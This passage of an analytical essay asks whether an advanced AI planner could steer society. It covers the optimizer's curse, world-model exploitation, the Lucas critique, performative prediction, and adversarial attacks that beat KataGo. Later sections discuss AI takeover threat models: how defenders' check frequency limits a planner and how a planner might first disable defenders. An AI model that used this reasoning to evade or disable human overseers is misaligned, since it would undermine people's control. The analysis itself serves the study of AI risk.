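If changing course costs nothing, the decision-maker can wait for the latest forecast and doesn't need earlier ones. If it is costly, an early warning helps, because gradual changes cost less than sudden ones. When α is 1, moving X by 10 in one period costs 50, while moving it by 1 in each of ten periods costs 5 in total. But Millner and Heyen find that accurate short-range forecasts can be much more valuable than accurate long-range ones, even when changing course is costly, the distant future is very uncertain and the decision-maker cares a lot about it.

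This weakens Barak and Edelman's argument that extra ability brings little advantage over long horizons. A planner may pursue a goal for 20 years without needing a 20-year forecast. If it forecasts the next month and adjusts to what happens better than its rivals do, it may gain an advantage month after month. But the model doesn't show how large that advantage would be. The decision-maker in the model adapts to a world that changes regardless of what it does, whereas a planner trying to steer society has to change it, perhaps while others try to steer it elsewhere.

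The model also assumes that every decision can be revised. In a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises people to "keep conscious of the fact that you can always adjust". Millner and Heyen mention an exception, a farmer's decision about what to plant. Once the seeds are in the ground, a better forecast a month later comes too late for that year's crop.

### When the planner can't correct its mistakes

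Some actions can't be undone. A doctor who gives too little of a drug can give more, but can't take back a fatal dose. Feedback still works if the planner can approach the target from the safe side, as a doctor does by starting with a low dose and raising it. Otherwise, the model has to be accurate enough to get the action right the first time.

When results arrive slowly, the planner has to rely on its model for longer. A forester who plants the wrong species may not find out for decades, and by then will have planted many more trees. Until the results arrive, the forester is in effect following an open-loop plan, so errors can build up. On the pinball table, going three bounces without a correction lets an error grow 125-fold. After a long delay, the planner also has to correct cautiously, like the thermostat that acts on old readings.

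Hidden results can be worse, because the planner may not know that anything is wrong. If people conceal their opinions, a government that adjusts its policies until the polls look good may have changed only what people tell pollsters. Stronger corrections would not help, because they would still be based on misleading polls.

A one-time attempt, such as a bid for power that would expose the planner if it failed, gives no chance to learn from failure, but it may still allow feedback along the way. Mission controllers can correct a spacecraft's course several times between the Earth and the moon, even though a crew that crashes on landing can't try again. A planner can also rehearse in a simulation or on a smaller scale. But a simulation built from the planner's own model contains that model's errors, and a small trial can't reveal a problem that appears only at full scale.

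## What happens when a plan is optimised against a flawed model?

If a planner tests one plan in a flawed simulation, the forecast may be too high or too low. If it tests 100 plans and keeps the one with the best forecast, that forecast is probably too high. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates it, and testing more plans gives the planner more chances to find an overestimated one.

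### A hundred useless fertilisers

Suppose a gardener tests 100 fertilisers that have no effect, and estimates how many percentage points each one adds to the germination rate. The estimates are independent and right on average, with a standard error of 1 point. Each estimate has a 97.7 per cent chance of being below 2, so the chance that all 100 are below 2 is 0.977¹⁰⁰, or about 10 per cent. On average, the highest estimate is about 2.5. If the gardener buys the fertiliser with that estimate, they will expect 2.5 extra points, but the germination rate will not change.

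Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They calculated that, when all the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.85 standard errors with three options and 1.54 with ten. The shortfall grows slowly after that, and even with a million useless fertilisers, the winner would look only about 4.9 points better than it is.

A planner tends to overestimate the option it chooses even when the options aren't equally good. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's estimate, while its true value is no higher. The planner therefore overestimates the chosen option by at least as much as it overestimates the best one, and its error about the best one is zero on average. Real differences between the options make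 the disappointment smaller. For three options one standard error apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of their original figure of 0.22, which came from a mistake in their simulation.

The curse is common in practice. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers on data-driven decisions from the journal *Management Science*. All but two used a model estimated from data to predict the benefit of their recommended policy, a method that the curse makes too optimistic.

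### Shrinking the estimates

The gardener can correct for the curse by discounting each estimate. Let s be the standard error of an estimate and t the standard deviation of the fertilisers' true effects. If both follow a bell curve and the average true effect is zero, the best guess at a fertiliser's true effect is its estimate multiplied by

1 / (1 + (s/t)²)

For the useless fertilisers, t is zero, so the multiplier is zero and the gardener expects nothing from any of them. If s and t are both 1, the multiplier is ½. The highest of 100 estimates then averages about 3.5. The gardener halves it to about 1.8, which is also the chosen fertiliser's average effect.

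Shrinking can change the choice as well as the forecast. If t is 1, an estimate of 2 points with a standard error of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while an estimate of 5 points with a standard error of 2 shrinks to 1. The gardener should therefore buy the first fertiliser, whose original estimate was lower but more precise.

The gardener needs to know s and t to make this correction, and Ben-Haim considers finding them the main problem with it. Suppose the gardener believes that s is 1 when it is actually 3. The highest of the 100 estimates is now about 7.9, which the gardener halves to 4, but the chosen fertiliser adds only about 0.8. If better soil would have added a guaranteed 2 points, the gardener was wrong to choose the fertiliser.

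Systematic errors are worse, because shrinking corrects only for luck. Suppose that ten of the 100 useless fertilisers make seeds germinate sooner without making more of them germinate. If the gardener counts seedlings after five days instead of ten, the count might overestimate each of these ten by 5 points. One of them will then almost certainly have the highest estimate, about 6.5 points. A gardener who assumes that s and t are both 1 will expect 3.3 extra points and get none. If the gardener sows 100 times as many seeds, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the multiplier rises to 0.99, so the gardener expects 5.1 extra points and still gets none.

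### Where the model has no data

A planner with a learned world model generates its own sequences of actions, and there are far too many to test. Suppose the model wrongly predicts a perfect outcome for one sequence in a million. Someone who checks 1,000 random sequences will almost certainly conclude that the model is fine, but a planner that searches ten million will almost certainly find such a sequence and choose it. This is called *model exploitation*. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that the search concentrates on actions for which the model's errors happen to be favourable, even if such errors are rare in the data.

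The search also tends to move outside the model's training data. A model trained on careful drivers has no data about driving on mountain roads at 200 km/h. If it happens to predict an early and safe arrival, nothing in its training has corrected that prediction, and a planner that minimises travel time will act on it.

In *When to Trust Your Model*, a study of reinforcement learning, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019) derived a bound on how far a plan's real reward could fall below its predicted reward. Taken literally, the bound implied that a planner should never use a learned model. But they also found that the more data a model was trained on, the more slowly its error grew as behaviour moved away from that data. This justified using the model for a few steps at a time, starting from situations that had actually occurred. In their simulated tasks, short predictions from several models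 were enough to keep the planner from exploiting the models' errors.

A model can pass ordinary accuracy tests and still lead to bad plans. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) started with a model that a planner used to balance a pole on a cart, earning a reward of 176. They then adjusted the model's last layer to make the planner do as badly as possible without making the predictions less accurate on test data. The reward fell to 98, while the accuracy score rose slightly. They searched for this bad model deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would arise by accident. But they also trained 1,000 models for the pole and 2,400 for a simulated running robot, and found no clear link between a model's accuracy on data covering the full range of situations and the reward the planner earned with it.

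### Longer searches, worse plans

More recently, Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens as planners keep searching inside published world models. These models predict how a camera image will change, using a compressed form of the image produced by an image-recognition network. In one task, Wall, an agent has to pass through a door into another room. The planner tries 300 random action sequences, keeps the 30 whose predicted results are closest to the goal, and draws the next 300 from around those. It normally does this for 30 rounds.

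After every round, Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current best plan on 148 versions of the task. The plans succeeded 56 per cent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, although the predicted results kept improving. The final plan after 30 rounds failed on about half of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

The cause was a systematic error in the training data, where the agent moved twice as far per action in the images as in the recorded positions. The model learned both distances, so it underestimated by half how much an action changed the position, and the search settled on actions that were too large. Early on, the search still found real improvements. After 10 rounds, an average of 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real, but after 20 rounds this had fallen to 44 per cent.

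Wall was an unusually bad case. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In six of them, the final plan failed on at most 8 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other seven, it failed on 14 to 68 per cent.

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same pattern with a four-legged robot in a simulated maze. The planner adjusted its actions in small steps, each in the direction the model predicted would help most. The real distance from the goal, measured on the model's own scale, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and was 23.4 after 90. Meanwhile, the gap between the real and predicted distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

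The same model was still useful for comparing ordinary actions. When Liu and colleagues gave it eight action sequences from its training data, it picked the best one 27 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. When the eight came from a long search, it picked the best only 12 per cent of the time, because the search had already used all the information the model could provide about them.

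The search method matters too. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared small-step search with random sampling in a simple maze, and the gap between prediction and reality grew only with small-step search. Tian and colleagues also found no lost problems with sampling in that maze, but they found many on Wall, so sampling isn't safe in general.

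### What helps?

The table shows how often the planner's final plan succeeded on Wall after Tian and colleagues changed the search or the model.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None (30 rounds) | 39% |
| Twice as many rounds | 28% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| No actions larger than those in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
| Penalty when five models disagree | 61% |
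| Penalty when actions don't match their predicted results | 76% |
| Retraining on corrected positions | 82% |

An *ensemble* is a group of models trained separately for the same job. The models tend to make different mistakes where they have little data, so disagreement between them is a warning that their predictions may be wrong. On Wall, using an ensemble helped, but much less than correcting the data did. This is probably because all five models had learned from the same wrong positions, and disagreement can't reveal a mistake that they all make.

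The penalty for mismatched actions worked better. A small extra network estimated from the predicted images how much the agent must have moved to produce them. If this estimate didn't match the planned actions, the plan scored worse. But in some cases where the search had caused little trouble, the penalty lowered success, for example from 67 to 52 per cent in a block-pushing task.

A plan's failure is harder to foresee from the model's predictions alone. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) proposed training a planner to avoid situations where the model's predictions look unrealistic. On Wall, however, nearly every failed plan ended in a predicted state as close to the training data as a real image would be. The model scored a successful plan better than a failed one only 51 per cent of the time.

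Retraining a model on the results of its flawed plans does not always help. Agrawal and colleagues ran such plans from their planner in a simulator, then retrained the model on what happened. This raised success from 68 to 88 per cent in a simple maze but made no difference in two other tasks. Training the model on slightly altered examples, chosen to maximise its errors, raised success in all three tasks by 16 to 30 percentage points.

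Predicting only a short way ahead and replanning often limits the harm a bad forecast can do. But such short predictions may not show whether the planner is making progress. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) tested this on 16 simulated robot-arm tasks. The planner chose the actions whose predicted result looked most like an image of the finished task.

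| Planning method | Success |
|---|---|
| Five-step predictions, no feedback | 23% |
| Five-step predictions, replanning after every step | 30% |
| Thirty-step predictions, no feedback | 36% |
| Thirty-step predictions, replanning after every step | 52% |
| Five-step predictions with replanning and nearby subgoals | 76% |

A better model would not have solved this problem. When Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, five-step planning succeeded 92 per cent of the time with a target five steps away and 41 per cent with a target 20 steps away. Good plans sometimes need a detour, such as moving the gripper around an object before grasping it, but a detour looks like a mistake when judged over only five steps. The subgoals that helped came from an expert's demonstration, so a planner pursuing something nobody has done before would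 have to find its own. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports that success fell from 94 per cent on goals 25 steps away to 26 per cent on goals 100 steps away, and similarly attributes the drop to how the planner measures progress rather than to the world model.

Another remedy is to look for behaviour that works under many models. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Optimization* (2018), a method trained on an ensemble of models learned to control a simulated one-legged robot, while a planner that relied on replanning with a learned model failed completely. Like penalties for disagreement, this remedy works only if at least some of the models are right about what matters.

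### Does a coarser model leave less to exploit?

A coarser model can reduce this disappointment. Suppose the 100 useless fertilisers come from ten brands, ten from each, and the gardener compares only the average estimate for each brand. Each average has a standard error of about 0.32, and the gardener picks the best of ten instead of the best of 100, so the expected disappointment falls from 2.5 points to about 0.5. However, the gardener also loses the chance to find one good fertiliser in a poor brand.

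But a coarse model can also hide errors. The gardener who had watched only unheated trays of seeds would expect 83 per cent of a heated tray to germinate, when the true figure was 65 per cent. Five such gardeners would all make the same mistake, so comparing their forecasts would not reveal it. If heating seemed to offer even a small benefit, such as faster growth later on, all five would recommend it.

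There is some evidence that planners exploit coarse models too. Liu and colleagues studied a planner with several levels, in which the highest level chose places for a robot to head for and the lowest chose its movements. In failed runs, 2.3 per cent of the places the highest level chose were inside walls, compared with 0.9 per cent in successful runs on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues also mention earlier work in which a search over coarse actions exploited errors in the higher-level model. This evidence comes from learned levels in a few simulated tasks, so we can infer little from it about coarse models of a society.

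Coarsening therefore reduces random errors but can add systematic ones. Whether it helps on balance depends on closure, which has to hold for the unusual actions a search finds as well as the ordinary ones in the data.

### Paying for robustness

The planners in these experiments were naive. Most simply chose the plan with the best forecast. A defender of the macrostate reply can fairly say that a capable planner would be more careful. People are suspicious of an investment advertised as returning 40 per cent a year, and a superintelligence could be at least as suspicious of its own best-looking plan. It could discount its forecasts, prefer actions it has tried before, and accept a plan with a worse forecast that is harder to disrupt.

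A coarse target makes this easier, because the planner only has to get into the target region and gains nothing by going further. Ben-Haim describes a method called *robust satisficing* that suits this case. The planner sets the lowest result it would accept and picks the plan that can tolerate the largest error before falling below it. A plan's robustness is

(predicted result − lowest acceptable result) / typical size of the error

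Suppose one fertiliser is predicted to add 10 points with a typical error of 4, and another is predicted to add 8 with a typical error of 1. A gardener who needs 6 points should choose the second, because its robustness (the margin over the target divided by the typical error) is 2, compared with 1 for the first. If the gardener needs 9 points, they have to take the riskier first fertiliser, because the second is predicted to fall short.

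Restricting a plan to familiar actions also works, within limits. When Liu and colleagues used the model to choose among 100 proposals from a network trained on recorded behaviour, the robot ended up closer to its goal than after any amount of small-step search. Alrasheed and colleagues raised a robot controller's success rate from 65 to 77 per cent by using a world model to choose among eight actions the controller proposed. But on tasks with new objects or movements, all the controller's proposals were poor, and success stayed near zero with or without the model.

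These precautions all require the planner to know something about how its model might be wrong. It can discount a forecast by the right amount only if it knows how large its errors are compared with the real differences between plans. It can stay within what it has tested only if it recognises when an action is new in a way that matters, and the heated greenhouse would not look new to a gardener who never recorded the temperature. It also needs some reason to think that several models don't all share one mistake before it trusts their agreement. A planner that only suspects its model is wrong somewhere can't tell from that which plan to avoid.

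The planner can learn more by testing its plans. Tian and colleagues suggest carrying out a planner's successive plans on about 50 problems to see whether longer searches make them worse. This is easy in a simulator. A planner acting on an economy or a government might be able to test parts of its plan, but could rarely test the whole plan 50 times. Without such tests, it has to choose between a modest plan it has good reason to trust and an ambitious one whose forecast may be badly wrong. A planner with little to lose may choose the ambitious plan, and other people could suffer from the attempt even if it fails.

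## What changes when people react to the plan?

People often behave differently once they notice a policy, hear a forecast or feel threatened, so a model that was accurate before the planner acted may be wrong afterwards. A bedroom, by contrast, responds to heat the same way whether or not anyone has a plan for it. People can make the model wrong just by looking after their own interests, even if they don't oppose the plan.

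### Inflation that people expect

Around 1970, the large models economists used for forecasting implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted permanently higher inflation. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such models could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for choosing between policies. They describe how people behaved under the old policy, and a new policy changes that behavior. Economists call this the *Lucas critique*.

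One of his examples concerns a firm that sees the price of its product rise. If customers want more of this product in particular, the firm should produce more. If all prices are rising, it has no reason to. The firm can't tell which is happening, so it responds only to price rises that it didn't expect. In a simplified version with invented numbers,

output above normal (in per cent) = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

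Suppose inflation has varied around 2 per cent for years, and firms expect 2 per cent. In the data, each extra point of inflation comes with half a per cent more output. A government that trusts this pattern raises inflation to 6 per cent and expects output to be 2 per cent higher permanently. In the first year, output rises as expected. Then firms come to expect 6 per cent inflation, and the extra output disappears while the inflation remains. If the government goes back to 2 per cent inflation, output falls 2 per cent below normal until firms adjust again.

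The government could try to keep inflation above what firms expect. If firms always expect last year's inflation, the government needs to raise it every year, from 6 per cent to 10, then 14, then 18. But once firms notice the pattern, they will expect the next four-point rise too, and even this strategy will stop working.

The figure of 0.5 can change as well. In Lucas's model it equals

β × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

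where β is how strongly firms respond to a price rise that they believe is specific to their product, τ² is the variance of such rises and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If all three are 1, the result is 0.5. If the government's surprises make σ three times as large, the result is 0.1, because firms learn that most price rises tell them nothing about demand for their own product. Each surprise then has a fifth of its former effect.

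Expectations can also make a policy stronger. The standard estimate of a tax credit's effect on investment assumed that firms believed the credit was permanent. Lucas considered a credit that firms know will come and go, staying off for five years on average and on for one. He calculated that switching it on would have about 4.5 times the standard effect, because firms would hurry to invest before it ended. He expected a more realistic treatment of delays to lower this figure somewhat.

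Expected inflation is a coarse variable, so a planner can sometimes fix a coarse model by adding it. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a way to let expectations adjust inside an existing model and applies it to two models of the American economy.

But Lucas thought this repair works only if people understand the new policy. When a government openly changes its rule, a forecaster has some hope of predicting how people will respond. When it makes a series of unexplained decisions, people discover the pattern gradually, in ways that nobody can forecast. Lucas concluded that governments must explain their policies to citizens if they want to predict how citizens will respond. A planner that relies on secrecy can use the old regularities until people notice, but its model gives it little basis for predicting what they will do next.

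The economist Charles Goodhart had made a similar point at a conference in Sydney in 1975, when he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". By his own account, reposted in *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he meant this as a humorous aside. Central banks had set targets for the money supply because it had been a good predictor of other things they cared about. The oil shock and other upheavals of 1973 and 1974 would have weakened many such relationships anyway, but the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the banks had targeted.

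Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine rather than coincidental, but that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that people now use the name for almost any case where optimizing hard for a measure backfires. That includes a planner exploiting the errors in a fixed model. In Goodhart's original case, however, the model may have been right until the planner used it.

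### Forecasts that change the outcome

A planner can keep updating its model as people react. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies whether this updating ever ends. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a traffic service forecasts how many cars will cross a bridge each morning. If drivers expected an empty bridge, 900 would cross, and every two cars in the forecast persuade one driver to go another way:

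cars = 900 − 0.5 × forecast

Each day the service forecasts the number of cars that came the day before. If it starts with 900, only 450 cars come. It then forecasts 450, and 675 come. The next daily counts are about 563, 619 and 591, and they settle at 600. A forecast of 600 produces 600 cars, so the service forecasts 600 again the next day. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*.

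They prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most

ε × β/γ

Here ε measures how strongly outcomes respond to a change in the model, β is the fastest rate at which the slope of the error penalty can change, and γ is the penalty's minimum curvature. If εβ/γ is below 1, repeated retraining settles on a single stable model. For squared errors, β and γ are equal, so ε only has to be below 1. In the bridge example, ε is 0.5. If each forecast car deterred 1.2 drivers instead, the swings would grow until the bridge was packed one day and empty the next.

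Some reactions rule out any stable forecast. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, an event always happens if its forecast probability is below one half and never happens otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

They also simulated a bank that predicts which borrowers will default, using real borrowers' records but simulated reactions. Applicants altered details such as their number of credit lines to look safer, and the bank retrained its model on the altered data. The model settled within a few rounds when the details were hard to alter, and never settled when they were easy enough to alter. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives conditions under which a model settles when people's reactions also depend on their current state.

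A planner with a stable model may still miss the target. If the city wants 500 cars on the bridge, a perfectly accurate forecast of 600 doesn't help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can shape what people do and match it closely by one measure, yet have the highest possible average error by another. For example, a forecaster could turn every outcome into a coin toss and correctly announce a 50 per cent chance.

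People's reactions to a forecast can also make them easier to predict. Suppose an event's chance of happening is 70 per cent plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50 per cent. A forecast of 75 per cent is then exactly right. A forecast of 83 per cent is too high, but it has a smaller average squared error because it raises the true chance to about 77 per cent, which makes the outcome less uncertain. Something similar seems to have happened in financial markets. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) cites MacKenzie and Millo's finding that a formula for pricing options became accurate because traders began to use it.

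### Speed against cleverness

So far we have assumed that nobody is trying to stop the planner. We can think of an opponent as a second controller that acts on the same system but has a different target.

One reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay suggested that chaos makes the world easier to steer, because a tiny push can have enormous effects later. A second reader objected that the world also contains other controllers, which can cancel the planner's interventions if they observe and correct more often than it does, even if they are much less intelligent.

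Suppose a planner can push some quantity by one unit an hour and wants to move it 100 units, after which nobody can move it back. A defender checks at regular intervals and reverses any movement. The table shows how far the quantity moves between checks.

| Hours between checks | If the pushes simply add up | If the displacement also doubles every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 |
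| 7 | 7 | 127 |

A defender who checks every six hours holds out indefinitely in both cases, without knowing what the planner intends or predicting anything. But when displacements double, checking every seven hours is too slow.

The same reader added that defenders can act at random, so that even a very intelligent opponent can't predict them. Suppose a building has ten doors, and a guard watches one each night. An intruder who has worked out the guard's routine will never meet the guard. If the guard picks a door by rolling a ten-sided die, every intruder has a one-in-ten chance of being caught each night, however clever they are. A plan that needs 50 undetected visits then has about a 0.5 per cent chance of success. A plan that needs only one visit still has a 90 per cent chance, and an intruder who knows there is only one guard can work that out.

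The reader admitted that the argument also fails if the planner can disable the defenders, which a capable planner might try to do first. Defenders use coarse models too, and may not notice a change in something they don't measure. If they do notice, they may fail to coordinate. Suppose five authorities each have an independent 80 per cent chance of acting in time. The plan almost certainly fails if any one of them can stop it alone, but they stop it only 33 per cent of the time if all five have to act. Small conquering armies have sometimes benefited from such divisions among their opponents.

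Above all, the argument implies that the faster side has the advantage, and that may not be the defender. Software can check a measurement thousands of times a second, while a parliament may take months to respond. People would be much better placed if they had automated defences and trusted them enough to let them act without waiting for approval.

### Winning without predicting the moves

An amateur playing chess against a strong program can be almost sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. The program can also win without predicting the amateur's moves, by looking for positions that are good whatever the opponent does. People who worry about AI often use this analogy to explain how a planner could win a conflict that nobody could forecast in detail.

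The analogy is a fair reply to the claim that a planner must foresee every reaction. But chess players start with equal forces, see the whole board and can't change the rules. A chess program can also practice by playing millions of games. In a conflict with a whole society, a planner might start with far less than its opponents.

A match at Go, a board game in which players surround territory with stones, suggests how much a head start can matter. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He said he chose this handicap because humans can't beat an AI in an even game.

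In the first game, KataGo's second move was so unusual that it made a month of preparation useless, according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin thought the move was about a one-point mistake, but he lost. In the second game, he steered play into a long standard sequence. By the time it ended, a quarter of the board was settled, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. This left KataGo with fewer variations to create later, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. Shin therefore had less to predict, though he could not predict KataGo any better than before. He won that game and the next.

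Three games are too few to measure the gap between Shin and KataGo. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes Shin as saying he still can't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and some analysts had thought a human might need six.

### A superhuman program with a blind spot

Much weaker players have beaten KataGo without any head start. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to defeat it. This program could run KataGo's neural network on any position but couldn't read the network's internal settings. It practised against a copy of KataGo that did not learn from its defeats. Training the program took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

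The attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions before each move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo searched ten million positions, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72 per cent of 50 games. But the attacker loses to human amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

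The attacker's world model was crude too, because it assumed that KataGo chooses moves without searching ahead. A much more accurate model of KataGo gave no better results in tests where KataGo searched up to 128 positions, and letting the attacker search further ahead didn't help either. The attacker could win by exploiting one weakness, even if its model was wrong about much else. A Go expert on the team learned the attacker's strategy from game records and used it without a computer's help to win over 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

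KataGo's developers responded by adding examples of the trick to its training. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new versions. But after further training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 positions per move.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences more thoroughly: more training on examples of the trick, nine alternating rounds of attack and defence, and a different type of neural network. New attackers beat all three. The table shows how often, and includes one result from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

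| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of the trick (December 2023 version) | 4,096 | 65% |
| Examples of the trick (December 2023 version) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Examples of the trick (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, against the attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

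The attacker that won 81 per cent of its games had used less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program it beat. The attacker won only 4 per cent of games when that program searched 4,096 positions. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. Human players find these variations about equally easy to handle, but the program had to learn each one separately.

Stopping a known attack took relatively little computing. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program that kept learning during the contest might hold out better. This fits the argument about feedback, since KataGo was far more skilled than its attackers but only they could adjust to their opponent.

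Later evidence is more scattered but supports the same conclusion. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can now beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine handicap stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). This is a player's claim, not the result of a controlled test. Outside Go, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that retrained AI systems still collapsed when their attackers retrained too.

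In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), software agents took turns improving attacks on a humanoid robot and defences against them. When the defenders set limits on suspicious sensor readings, the attackers learned to stay just below those limits. Of 40 attacks on an undefended robot, 30 stopped it from reaching its goal. With defences in place, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs against those 30 attacks. It also failed in 16 of 30 runs against the other ten attacks, which had not stopped the undefended robot, so the defences may sometimes have made things worse.

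Both sides of the dispute about AI can draw on these experiments. They show that a planner can be superhuman on average and still lose to a crude opponent, so people might be able to stop a system much more capable than themselves. But the attackers found the weakness by playing a copy of KataGo repeatedly, and people might have no copy of a hostile AI, or no time to practise. The planner might also rehearse. It could test an attack on widely used software as often as needed, though it could hardly do the same with a government.

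### When a reaction defeats the plan

A plan fails if it depends on people not reacting to it. In the inflation example, no steady policy keeps output above normal, because the gain comes entirely from surprise. A better model would let the government predict this but wouldn't give it another way to raise output. If the government instead aimed for steady inflation of 6 per cent, expectations would help, because firms that expect 6 per cent tend to raise their prices to match.

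Other reactions change the steps needed to reach a goal without putting it out of reach. A city that wants 500 cars on the bridge can introduce a toll and raise it a little each week until the count falls to 500. As with the thermostat, feedback lets the city reach its target without knowing why each driver crosses or how many will switch to the bus.

But drivers who dislike the toll might instead persuade the council to abolish it. The city could still count cars perfectly but would have no way to control their number. A planner with a coarse model is most vulnerable to such reactions, because a model of traffic may not include the council. To allow for them, the planner has to track what its opponents can see, how quickly they can act and whether they can take away its controls. These are coarse variables too, but opponents have good reason to hide them.

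## How well have people and AI systems predicted large-scale outcomes?

If a few broad variables are enough to predict a society's future, some people should have done it already. This is hard to check because many old long-range predictions are too vague to judge, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. A useful test needs precise questions, probabilities written down in advance, and enough time to see what happens.

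### Bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the accuracy of predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In both years, the forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country.

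Tetlock chose national borders and nuclear status as topics to give the forecasters a fair chance. Both change slowly and for reasons that people partly understand. Forecasting them in 1997 was harder than predicting that Iceland would not build a nuclear weapon, but easier than naming the American president of 2022, which nobody could have done.

The *Brier score* measures the error. If a forecaster gives an event the probability f, and x is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

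(f − x)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares specialists, who had studied the topic professionally, with educated generalists and two simple rules. One rule always predicts no change, and the other gives every case the average rate of change over the period, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

| Topic and horizon | No change | Average rate | Generalists | Specialists |
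|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear specialists forecast well even 25 years ahead. On average they gave a 72 per cent chance to the declarations that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't. A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country that went nuclear than to one that did not. Specialists did so about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for generalists.

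Borders were harder to predict. Expertise made no difference, and the error grew about two and a half times as fast as the forecast horizon lengthened. If that trend continued, border forecasts looking a little over 50 years ahead would be no better than answering "50 per cent" to every question.

Only three countries changed their nuclear status in the period: India and Pakistan in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. With so few changes, the specialists' impressive score could easily have been different. Tetlock and colleagues tested how much it would have changed under alternative histories. If Iran had built a bomb, the specialists would have scored slightly better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse than the generalists, because they had put the chance at 5 per cent and the generalists had put it at 13 per cent.

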